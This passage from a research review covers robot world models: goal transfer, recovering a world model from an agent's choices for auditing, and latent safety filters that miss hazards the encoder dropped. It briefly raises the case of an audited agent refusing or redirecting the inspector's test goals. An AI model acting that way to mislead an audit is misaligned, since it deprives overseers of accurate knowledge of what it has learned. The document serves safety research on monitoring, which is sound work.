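|---|---|---|---|
| **10 training tasks** | | | |
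| Training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| New tasks, no practice | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| New tasks, after practice | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| **45 training tasks** | | | |
| Training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| New tasks, no practice | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| New tasks, after practice | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

Without practice on the new tasks, reconstruction made almost no difference. After practice, the agents with reconstruction had somewhat higher success rates. Anand and colleagues still report no benefit, because they judged the agents by *cumulative regret*, which adds up every failure during practice and so also measures how fast an agent learns. Agents with earlier training learned the new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch, so some of their earlier learning was reusable.

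Anand and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak transfer. The training tasks determined what data the agent collected, and those data may not have covered what the new tasks required. Training on reward may also have made the model over-represent features that mattered for the old tasks, and the researchers suggest that value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks. The agent's memory held only 15 frames. Having to discover the new reward by trial and error may have been the main obstacle.

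That last difficulty limits what we can learn from the experiment about correcting a goal. These agents had to find the new reward, whereas the hospital's engineer would give it to the robot. An agent could fail this test even if its model contained all the information the task needs. But if missing information had been the main problem, reconstruction should have helped more than it did.

### Models trained without a task

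*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the engineer's procedure. Its agents explored without a task and then had to use the resulting models for tasks. The study compared 24 *intrinsic objectives* for guiding the exploration, which are rewards an agent calculates for itself. Nine were forms of curiosity, which mostly reward surprise or uncertainty in prediction. Four rewarded visits to rarely seen states, and eleven rewarded the agent for having distinguishable effects on its surroundings.

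All the agents are built on DreamerV3, and they combine the objectives with three ways of learning a representation. Ordinary DreamerV3 reconstructs observations. NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer have no decoder. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's output for the next observation, while R2-Dreamer matches its latent state to the encoder's output for the current observation. All three keep Dreamer's usual comparison of predicted and encoded latent states, so the two without a decoder are latent-prediction models.

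NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer use a loss based on correlations to stop the encoder from mapping every observation to the same output. The loss is low when each number in the model's output correlates strongly with the corresponding number in the encoding and as little as possible with the others. A number that never changes has no correlation with anything, so the loss penalises it. The loss therefore pushes the model to keep many different kinds of information, whether or not any reward depends on them.

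In the main test of transfer, a simulated two-legged walker explored for a million steps in an environment made for a standing task. Keller and colleagues then trained new reward predictors and policies for standing, walking and running, using only simulated experience from the model. The results depended on the input:

- **Joint readings.** When the agent received the positions and speeds of its own joints as numbers, R2-Dreamer supported strong transfer to walking and running. A decoder wasn't necessary.
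- **Camera images.** When it had to work out its posture and movement from pictures, DreamerV3 did particularly well, both with curiosity and with the objectives that reward rarely seen states.

Joint readings already contain most of the information the new goals require, so an encoder has little to extract and few distractions to discard. With images, the encoder has to extract the relevant information, and the reconstruction loss makes it retain more of the image's content.

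Reconstruction also did best overall in Craftax, a fast version of the Crafter game, which the agents played from images. Before any practice directed at the game's own reward, the best of these agents reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on that reward. The objectives that reward distinguishable effects were an exception because they worked better without a decoder.

Keller and colleagues then let the agents practise for 500,000 steps in Craftax with the game's reward. They kept each agent's model and stored experience but replaced its reward predictor and policy with untrained ones. The best agent combined reconstruction with Never Give Up, an objective that rewards states that are new both within an episode and over the agent's whole life. It scored 15.8, while an agent starting from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to match it.

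That comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration before practice began. For a single goal, learning from scratch would have taken less experience in total. Exploring first is worthwhile if people will reuse the model for several goals, or if practice steps are much harder to obtain than exploration steps, as may well be the case when practising a new task in the real world is dangerous.

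These results show that a model can be useful for goals it wasn't trained on. They don't show how a task-trained model would compare, because Keller and colleagues stopped task rewards from changing any of the world models during exploration. The three representation methods also differ in their extra networks and loss weights, so the experiment compares whole designs rather than losses alone.

The walker's new goals were also unusually easy to anticipate, because a model that predicts how a body moves has to represent its speed, even when running isn't the goal. A harder test used a simulated kitchen, where agents using DreamerV3 had to operate different objects. One curiosity method opened the microwave every time, but none of the 24 methods opened the hinged cabinet. Only one method ever operated the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts, and reconstruction can't teach a model what a burner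 does if the agent never turns it on.

Training a new policy for longer inside a fixed model could also slow its later learning from real experience. In Craftax, 50,000 simulated updates instead of 5,000 improved the policy's first attempts but slowed its later learning. With 500,000 updates, its first attempts were no better and its later learning was much worse. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model may have simulated familiar states well but represented the steps needed for further progress poorly, so the policy became committed to what the model already covered. In the walker task with camera images, more simulated training helped throughout.

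An agent's existing policy can also keep it from collecting the data that would show its model is out of date. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, trained agents in a maze where lava blocked a shortcut, and then made the lava safe. DreamerV2, an earlier version of Dreamer, never found the shortcut. When safe lava became harmful instead, it adapted fully. The environment changed here as well as the reward, but someone correcting a goal could face the same problem, because a policy that always avoids something gathers no evidence about it.

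### A proof that general agents contain a model

There is a strong argument that capable agents will have accurate models however we train them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, even if it has no separate world model. The paper also gives a procedure for recovering that knowledge from the agent's choices.

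The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or to take a certain action in it, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal can be a sequence of these, or a choice between sequences, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer to report it to. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

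An agent with policy $\pi$ is competent up to depth $n$ if, for every goal $\psi$ of at most that depth,

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

Here $P(\psi \mid \pi)$ is the probability that the agent achieves the goal, and $\delta$ is its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible policy. An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ succeeds at least 90% as often as the best policy.

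The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that there are at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that its policy involves no randomness. If $p$ is the true probability of moving to one particular state after a given action in a given state, the policy then determines an estimate $\hat p$ with

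$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The model's error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it satisfies the condition for deep enough goals.

The recovery procedure works by offering the agent a choice between two outcomes. Suppose an inspector wants to know how often the hospital robot would skid if it took a wet corner at full speed, and the true probability is 0.3. The inspector gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

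1. take the corner at full speed 20 times and skid at most $r$ times;
2. take it 20 times and skid more than $r$ times.

The inspector also requires a different first action for each, so that the robot's first move reveals its choice. If $r$ is 5, the robot has a 42% chance of skidding at most five times and a 58% chance of skidding more often, so an optimal robot chooses "more than five". If $r$ is 6, the chances are 61% and 39%, so it chooses "at most six". The inspector raises $r$ one step at a time, sees the choice switch at 6, and estimates the probability as $6/20 = 0.3$. The inspector needs only the robot's first moves, so the robot never has to take the corner.

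A less reliable robot gives a less precise answer. With $\delta = 0.3$, it could also choose "at most five" when $r$ is 5, because 42% is more than 70% of 58%. The inspector might then see the switch at 5 and estimate 0.25.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. None of their agents met the competence condition, because each failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell at about the rate in the theorem as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the result doesn't require competence at every goal, at least in a small environment.

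The depth of the goals matters, however. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach the desired state, not how likely that action is to succeed.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. For an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ that can handle goals of depth 101, the maximum error for an event with probability 0.3 is about 0.07. For an event with probability 0.001, it is about 0.005, or about five times the probability. An agent could therefore treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible and still meet the condition. Ruling this out would require an agent that can handle goals of depth greater than 2,200.

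The theorem doesn't cover irreversible harm. The procedure requires the agent to return to the same state repeatedly, so Richens and colleagues assume that every state can be reached from every other. A robot that has broken a vase, for example, can't return to the earlier state unless someone mends or replaces the vase.

### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. One extension covers agents that choose actions at random. It requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that always chooses between the two alternatives by coin flip succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, yet its choices carry no information about the environment. Below that limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the bound is looser than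 for an agent without randomness.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The inspector can have the robot choose between trying to skid once and trying to take the corner cleanly several times in a row, instead of counting skids in 20 attempts. With a skid probability of 0.3, three clean corners have a probability of $0.7^3 = 0.343$, so an optimal robot chooses them over one skid. Four clean corners have a probability of only 0.240, so it chooses the skid. From these two choices, the inspector can infer that the skid probability is between 0.276 and 0.318. The error with such goals shrinks faster, in proportion to $(\log n)/n$.

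The other extension covers environments where the agent can't see the full state. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. These goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make each required attempt, even if it can't tell that it has. To choose well, it only needs to know at the start which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if taking longer were penalized, as it is when later rewards are discounted.

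The guarantee also depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state. If goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the hidden facts. For example, if the robot's goal is for its camera to show a delivered parcel, it can succeed without any information about a patient behind a curtain. In practice, designers often have to calculate rewards from sensor readings, so the guarantee may not cover the hidden facts an overseer most wants to ask about.

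### What the theorem implies for an agent with one goal

The theorem gives no guarantee for an agent trained on a single reward. MuZero doesn't take a goal as input, so an inspector can't offer it a choice between outcomes. In the vase example, the robot takes the same short route whether or not there is a vase, so no procedure that looks only at its actions could recover anything about the vase.

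Letcher and colleagues' result on recovering an environment from Q-values for a single reward doesn't help here either, because it requires the reward to distinguish the states in question.

Training on many goals helps only with the distinctions those goals require. If drip stands never affect a robot's movement, it might be able to deliver anything to any room, in any order, without representing them. An inspector who treated each room as a state could recover an accurate model of how the robot moves between rooms, but that model would not include drip stands. This fits Grimm and colleagues' finding that only a large and varied set of value functions is enough to identify the environment.

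The theorem is therefore of little help to people who want to correct an agent's goal. An agent general enough for the theorem to apply could already pursue the new goal if asked. An agent with a narrow goal most needs a reusable model, but the theorem doesn't show that it has one. Developers can train on more goals or add labels for facts that matter to safety, but they again have to choose these in advance.

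### Whether a recoverable model is auditable

A recovered model would be easier to audit than a latent state because it is a table of probabilities for states the inspector has named, so anyone can compare its entries with what happens. The procedure doesn't need access to the agent's weights. Richens and colleagues see the procedure as a way to support safety proposals that require an accurate model of the environment, because the recovered model gets more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. It could also serve Ruthenis's plan of keeping the knowledge and discarding the policy.

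In practice, though, the inspector must describe each state in terms the agent accepts as a goal. A full table also grows very quickly. The experiment with 20 states and 5 actions had 2,000 probabilities to estimate, while a building with 10 rooms, 10 doors that can be open or shut, and 4 actions would have about 419 million. An inspector with a specific question could estimate just a few of these probabilities, but would have to know which ones.

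It is also hard to know how far to trust the answers. The error bound depends on $\delta$, which compares the agent with the best possible policy, and calculating what that policy could achieve generally requires the accurate model the inspector is trying to obtain. Testing the agent on ordinary tasks wouldn't be enough, because the procedure uses strange goals, such as skidding more than five times, and an agent that is excellent at deliveries might choose badly between such goals. It might also refuse to pursue them, or pursue something else, and its choices would then be misleading evidence of what it had learned.

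Finally, the theorem concerns the real environment, not the agent's beliefs about it. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may know more than the procedure recovers, for example if it has a good model but plans badly. They also describe a variant that assumes the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, and recovers that model instead, including its mistakes. An auditor would often prefer this variant, since an audit should find false beliefs, such as one about a wet corner. But for both versions, Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses the recovered model when it plans.

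## Does the latent state keep the facts a safety check needs?

Engineers can audit a model before a robot starts work, and they can also have a program check each action while the robot is running. One such program, a *latent safety filter*, reads the latent state and a proposed action, and blocks the action if it predicts harm. The filter can account for a hazard only if the latent state records that hazard. In several experiments, the latent state lacked a fact the filter needed, either because the sensors didn't detect it or because the encoder dropped it. The researchers trained these world models to reconstruct observations or predict latent states, not on reward alone, so the results show that safety-relevant facts can go missing, but not that training on reward is the cause.

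### How the filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced latent safety filters for hazards that are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to describe in equations. In one experiment, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They built the filter in three steps and then ran it on the robot:

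1. They trained a world model on 1,300 recorded trajectories, including 150 in which a person used the arm to pick up the bag and spilled sweets.
2. They labelled the recorded images as safe or failed. A small network $\ell$ then learned to give a latent state a positive number if it was safe and a negative one if it had failed.
3. They trained another network to estimate a safety value $V$, which also covers failures that haven't happened yet:

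$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a} V(z'_a)\Big\}$$

4. When a person or a policy proposed an action, the filter predicted the next latent state and estimated its safety value. If the value was above a small threshold, the robot carried out the action. Otherwise the filter replaced it with the action its own safety policy rated safest.

Here $z'_a$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. Suppose the hospital robot is rolling quickly towards a glass door, and $\ell$ gives its current state 0.8. Braking leads to a state with a safety value of −0.2, and swerving to one with −0.5. Braking is the better option, so the current safety value is the smaller of 0.8 and −0.2. That value is negative because the robot can no longer avoid a crash, even though nothing has broken yet. In a simulated task where an arm lifted a block from between two others, $\ell$ indicated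 a failure only at step 28, when the neighbouring blocks had fallen. The safety value indicated the failure at step 14, when they began to tip.

The filter worked well when the images showed the relevant facts. Nakamura and colleagues tested it on a simulated car from 250 starting points where a crash was avoidable. The filter that used camera images kept the car safe in 240 cases, and a filter given the car's exact position did so in 246. In the block-lifting task, the filter reduced failures from 36% of runs to 20%. But Nakamura and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calculated filter would offer assurance only within the robot's "representation of the world".

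Even when the latent state is complete, a filter can fail if the world model predicts badly outside its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model that predicted a car would jump to a safe place when it was heading for a danger zone that no recorded trajectory had entered. Such prediction errors can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a model on data without right turns, the filter classified a state as unrecoverable if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

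### Two situations with one latent state

A latent safety filter has the same limitation as the network that predicted the cost of breaking a vase. If two situations share a latent state, the filter must give the same answer for a given action in both, even if the action is safe in only one. A better classifier or an extra monitor wouldn't help if it read the same latent state.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, distinguish two ways this can happen. Information passes from the true state $s$ to the observation $x$, and from there to the latent state $z$:

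$$s \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{sensors}\ }\; x \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{encoder}\ }\; z$$

If two states produce the same observation, every encoder gives them the same latent state. When a curtain hides a patient from the camera, for example, no change to the encoder can reveal the patient, though another sensor or a record of earlier images might. If the observations differ but the encoder gives them the same latent state, a second encoder can recover the difference from the same images. For example, it can detect a drip stand that is in plain view of the camera but missing from the first encoder's latent state.

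### Facts the camera doesn't show

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) mostly studied facts that were missing from the observation. In their first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. Colour images show whether the wax has melted but not how hot it is, whereas an infrared camera measures the heat directly. They trained one Dreamer world model on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, then built a safety filter on each.

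The arm's normal policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to make the arm lift it. With both cameras, the filter did this in time in all 20 trials. With colour images alone, it failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials. The colour-only filter often intervened before the wax was too hot, but the action it substituted left the pan on the hotplate.

To measure how much an observation $X$ reveals about the safety label $Y$, Kim and colleagues estimated their *mutual information* as a share of the total uncertainty about the label:

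$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A score of 0 means the observation gives no information about the label, and 1 means it determines the label. Colour images scored 0.221, infrared images 0.801, and the two together 0.853.

The same probes were 87% accurate with colour images and 97% accurate with infrared, which makes the colour images look much more useful than they were. If the wax is safe 90% of the time, a probe that always outputs "safe" is 90% accurate, but its mutual-information score is 0 because it uses nothing from the image.

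However, the score is only a lower bound, because Kim and colleagues calculated it from a linear probe on the encoder's output, and the probe can miss facts that are there. We also can't use the score to separate the two kinds of loss unless we know what the sensor shows.

A simulation tested this by controlling what each image contained. A vehicle heated up inside a hot zone, but colour images showed the damage only after it left. The filter that used only colour images learned to stop the vehicle inside the zone, where the damage would not be visible, and the vehicle overheated. The filter that also used infrared images drove the vehicle out in time.

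Training on safety labels didn't solve the problem in either heating experiment, even though Kim and colleagues used the failure classifier's errors to adjust the whole world model. This training can encourage an encoder to keep information that is visible in an image, but the encoder can't recover a temperature that the image doesn't show.

Training on infrared images helped even when the robot had no infrared camera. Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The encoder's mutual-information score was 0.15, so the current image was no more informative than before. The model seems to have learned that lifting the pan reduces the risk, without being able to tell how hot the wax was. Its filter therefore intervened earlier than the one with both cameras, and at much more variable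 temperatures.

In another experiment, colour images showed failures clearly but too late to prevent them. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the filter had to prevent spills. Colour images scored 0.962 because they show a spill as soon as it happens, but they don't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to over half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once.

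Kim and colleagues then adjusted the filters by *conformal calibration*, which sets each filter's threshold so that it misses only a small share of a set of recorded failures, here about 12%. If new failures resemble the recorded ones, the filter will miss about the same share of them. After calibration, the colour-only filter had to stop the arm at a predicted failure probability of 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the filter with touch.

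Both filters now let the arm spill rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed the movement in 60% of trials and the colour-only filter in 18%. Calibration made the colour-only filter about as safe as the filter with touch, but only by blocking many more harmless movements.

### A visible obstacle that the encoder dropped

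Mootz and colleagues studied the other kind of loss. A planner had to steer a ball to a goal in a small U-shaped maze. In each episode, they placed an obstacle somewhere in the maze. The encoder received the ball's position and velocity and two consecutive camera images, but only the images showed the obstacle. An action was a *hazard* if it made the ball hit a wall or the obstacle, either immediately or while braking afterwards.

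They measured how much the latent state limits a filter by sorting 96,000 recorded actions into cells. Each cell contained similar actions taken in similar latent states. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. If cell $j$ contains $n_j$ safe actions and $h_j$ hazards, the overlap is

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,h_j \ge 1} n_j}{\sum_j n_j}$$

If a filter makes one decision per cell and must block every recorded hazard, it has to block every cell that contains one, including the safe actions there. The overlap $D_0$ is therefore the smallest share of safe actions it can block, and it blocks exactly that share if it blocks no other cells.

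For example, suppose 100 safe actions and 10 hazards are divided among three cells. The first cell has 50 safe actions and no hazards, the second has 30 safe actions and one hazard, and the third has 20 safe actions and nine hazards. The filter has to block the second and third cells, which hold 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50%.

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, the filter read the latent state of an ordinary world model, trained to predict its next latent state and to infer which actions had been taken. The second used the same kind of model but added a training loss for predicting the safety labels. The third left the original world model unchanged and gave the filter a separate encoder, trained only to predict safety. All three filters used a trained classifier instead of the cells, with a threshold calibrated to let through about 2% of hazards.

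They also created 600 pairs of scenes to test whether each latent state recorded the obstacle. The two scenes in a pair had the same ball, speed and proposed action. Only the obstacle's position differed, which made the action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

| | Ordinary world model | World model also trained on safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
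| Hazards allowed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the obstacle allowed | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions blocked | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Scene pairs separated correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The scene pairs are the clearest evidence that the ordinary world model had dropped the obstacle from its latent state. Its filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, blocking both in 484 pairs and allowing both in 116. The two latent states differed slightly, but typically by only about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between unrelated scenes, which was too little for the classifier to use.

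The filter on the ordinary world model met its 2% target for allowed hazards overall, but it let through 15% of those caused by the obstacle. Conformal calibration controls only the average over all hazards, so a filter can often miss one kind if it reliably catches the others. Someone inspecting the hospital robot's filter would therefore want separate figures for patients, drip stands and walls.

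Without any filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. With the filter that used the separate encoder, it still reached 72%, and collisions fell to 7%. The other two filters prevented slightly more collisions but stopped the ball before it reached most goals.

Adding safety labels to the world model's training changed little, although the separate encoder learned about the obstacle from the same labels. The other loss terms may have outweighed the labels in the world model. Mootz and colleagues cite a proof that a latent-prediction loss can reach its minimum even when the encoder discards every unstable part of a system's motion. But the world model's encoder was also a transformer with 192 numbers in its latent state, while the separate encoder was a convolutional network with 20. Because the experiment compares complete designs,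 it can't show which difference mattered most.

Lost information also explains only part of the difference in blocked actions. Given the exact state, including the obstacle's position, the same type of classifier still blocked 25.9% of safe actions, which is closer to the ordinary world model's result than to the separate encoder's 16.1%. The separate encoder must also have arranged the facts in a way that was easier for the classifier to use.

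The overlap depends on the size of the cells. When Mootz and colleagues divided the latent states into 200 cells instead of 100, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate encoder. If every cell contained a single action, the overlap would be 0 even for an encoder that recorded nothing useful. The measure can therefore compare encoders with the same number of cells, but no single value shows that an encoder is adequate. It also doesn't set an upper limit on how well a trained classifier can perform, because a classifier can treat states in the same cell differently.

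All these results come from one maze and one world model. Mootz and colleagues trained each of the first two designs only once and calibrated the filters on random actions, whereas a planner chooses actions for a purpose.

### Whether a separate encoder is a reliable remedy

Other experiments were less favourable to separate encoders. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared filters that used a world model's frozen encoder with filters whose encoder was trained only for the filter's own task. The filters with their own encoder led to fewer failures in two of three simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl, and failure steps fell from 3.8 to 2.8 per episode. But the robot completed the task in only 2% of episodes, compared with 18% when the filter used the world model's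 encoder. As in the maze, the networks also had different architectures.

Tabbara and colleagues also continued training existing encoders, including the world model's, with the filter's loss. This reduced failures in 16 of 18 cases, but in a driving task it made five of the six filters more obstructive. With the world model's encoder, the car's success rate fell from 32% to 6%. Retraining an encoder also changes the latent states, so the old dynamics network no longer fits them. The filter then has to judge actions without simulating their results, unless engineers train a new dynamics network, which takes another day or two.

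A fact can also be present in the latent state but hard for a filter to use. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) let a user specify a hazard by giving the filter a picture of it. The filter then kept the robot away from latent states similar to the picture's. With the raw latent states of a Dreamer model, the filter classified 48% of unsafe states as safe. The team then trained a small network to convert latent states into a form where similar numbers meant similar positions, and the error fell to 8%. The positions must already have been in the latent state, because the small network had no other input.

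But that network had learned only about positions, so its output left out the direction the car was pointing. When the filter's safety value and policy used this output alone, the share of starting points from which the car stayed safe fell from 92% to 50%. A car's direction determines where it can go next, even if the safety label depends only on its current position. An encoder trained on safety labels can therefore drop facts that the labels don't require, just as a task-trained model can drop facts that reward doesn't require.

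### What a lossy encoder costs in guaranteed safety

Some engineers want a mathematical guarantee that a filter will keep the real system safe. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to carry a guarantee from the latent state over to the real system if the latent dynamics are accurate enough. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group as the maze study, shows that such a guarantee needs a second margin for what the encoder has dropped.

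Let $h(s)$ measure the safety of the true state $s$, with negative numbers meaning unsafe. The filter works with an estimate calculated from the latent state. If the filter keeps its estimate from falling too quickly, and the estimate isn't too optimistic for one chosen reference state per latent state, then

$$h(s_t) \;\ge\; -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar D\right)$$

The first term covers errors in the latent dynamics, where $\gamma$ is the largest error, $L$ is how steeply the safety estimate can change with the latent state, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the filter allows the estimate to fall. The second term, $\bar D$, is the largest drop in true safety between a reference state and any other reachable state with the same latent state. The result guarantees $h \ge 0$ only if the designer adds both terms to the filter's threshold.

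A cart balances a pole on a track that extends two metres to each side of the centre. Mootz and colleagues defined safety as $1 - |p|/2$, where $p$ is the cart's distance from the centre in metres. If an encoder gives the same latent state to a cart at the centre, with safety 1, and a cart 1.5 metres away, with safety 0.25, the second margin must be at least 0.75 when the centre is the reference. The filter would then have to treat almost the whole track as dangerous.

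A latent model can be accurate and still omit facts a safety check needs. Suppose the encoder records only the pole's angle and how fast it is turning. Without friction, the pole's movement doesn't depend on where the cart is, so the latent model can be perfect and $\gamma$ can be 0. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with identical latent states and actions throughout. One cart left the track after 9.0 seconds, and the other left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. No monitor that reads only latent states and actions could have told the two runs apart.

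The size of the second margin depends on how the dropped fact behaves over time. If a parcel sways on the hospital robot but soon settles, the encoder can ignore the swaying as long as a limited extra margin is added. But if a leaking drip bag makes a growing puddle outside the robot's view, and the danger grows with it, no fixed margin is enough. Mootz and colleagues prove that for linear systems, under some technical conditions, whether a guarantee is possible depends on this distinction.

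They also trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole. Each reduced the four numbers describing the true state to two. They trained all the encoders to predict their latent dynamics and to imitate an expert controller, and gave half of them an extra loss for recovering the cart's position. The extra loss didn't make the imitation worse. It reduced the typical estimate of the second margin from 0.80 to 0.03, though the error in the latent dynamics was, if anything, slightly larger.

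With the position loss, the filter could in principle guarantee safety on some part of the track for 29 of 30 encoders, given the estimated margins. Without it, the filter could do so for none of the 29 encoders that Mootz and colleagues could evaluate. Yet 59 of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track in the tests, so the encoders without the position loss behaved well in practice even though the method couldn't guarantee it. The encoders received the exact physical state, which a robot with a camera wouldn't have.

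### The missing test of reward-only models

The cart-and-pole encoders come closest to a test of task training. They had no reconstruction loss, and one of their two main losses was based on the expert's choice of action. But they also learned to predict their own latent dynamics, and none learned from reward. The experiment tested the effect of adding a safety-related loss and did not compare task-trained models with accuracy-trained ones.

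*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes a system whose value-equivalent world model also learns to predict a cost signal for unsafe behaviour. Because the model is trained on that signal, it can't show what happens when a hazard is absent from every training signal. Wang and colleagues say task-oriented models risk losing safety-relevant facts, but they infer this from how the models work and don't test it.

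No published experiment seems to have built the same safety filter on a reward-only model and on an accuracy-trained one. To compare the two kinds of model, researchers could train MuZero once in its ordinary form and once with a reconstruction loss, keep everything else the same, and use the scene pairs from the maze to check which model's latent state changes when only the obstacle moves. Isolating the effect of the loss would require a reward that doesn't depend on the obstacle and an obstacle that the ball can pass through. Otherwise the obstacle would affect the route to the goal, and even reward-only training would favor encoding the obstacle.

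## Does training for accuracy avoid these losses?

Training for accuracy penalises omissions that MuZero's loss ignores, but the penalty for omitting a hazard can be tiny, so an accuracy-trained model may also drop facts that critics of task-trained models often assume it would keep. A reconstruction loss weights facts by how much of the image they fill, and a latent-prediction loss favours facts that are easy to predict, neither of which has much to do with danger. Accuracy-trained models still have an advantage, because people can compare their predictions with what later happened. This comparison is good at finding errors when people check for specific events, but poor when they score the overall quality of a video.

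### Small objects in a pixel loss

Suppose the hospital robot's camera produces a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. A glass vial on the floor covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels and differs from the floor by 0.5 in brightness. If the decoder draws bare floor instead, the total squared error is

$$4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$$

Now suppose the decoder draws the vial perfectly but gets every pixel wrong by $e$. The total error is $4096\,e^2$, which reaches 1 when $e = 1/64$. Omitting the vial therefore adds no more error than making the whole picture 1.6% too bright, which few people would notice. If a vial appears in 5% of images, never drawing it adds an average error of 0.05 per image. Making every image about 0.35% too bright would add the same amount. In Dreamer, encoding an object that appears unpredictably can also raise the loss terms that compare predicted and encoded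 latent states, so the encoder may reach a lower total loss by leaving the object out.

Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, described this problem in the first version of Dreamer and called it *object vanishing*. They replaced the decoder with a contrastive loss, and their agent outscored Dreamer on five simulated manipulation tasks where small or thin objects had vanished from Dreamer's reconstructions.

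Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of size in *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*. They trained Dreamer to move an arm to a target and made the target smaller in successive versions. Once the target was less than five pixels across, the model represented its position poorly and the policy failed. Dreamer's loss includes a reward term, and the reward depended on the distance to the target, but this didn't make up for the weak signal from the pixels.

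Giving the target more weight in the loss fixed this, although the best weight varied between tasks. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes a more systematic version, which gives more weight to the pixels that affect the controller and deliberately accepts lower accuracy elsewhere. This weighting makes a reconstruction loss more like a task loss. A vial that the controller ignores would get a low weight, so engineers again have to know in advance what will matter.

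Task training can represent small objects that affect reward better than reconstruction does. MuZero must track the ball in Breakout to score as well as it does, even though a decoder trained on pixels left the ball out of its images.

### Latent prediction and unstable motion

Latent-prediction models avoid the problem of area because their loss doesn't score pixels. But their encoders can make prediction easy by dropping whatever is hard to predict, and in the extreme case by giving every observation the same latent state. Designers often prevent that extreme case with a regulariser, an extra loss term that forces latent states to vary. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that an encoder can satisfy both terms and still drop exactly the facts a controller needs. (JEPAs, or joint-embedding predictive architectures,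 are a family of latent-prediction models.)

The proof concerns unstable motion, in which a small deviation grows unless a controller corrects it, as when an upright pole starts to fall. Toso and colleagues study linear systems,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B a_t$$

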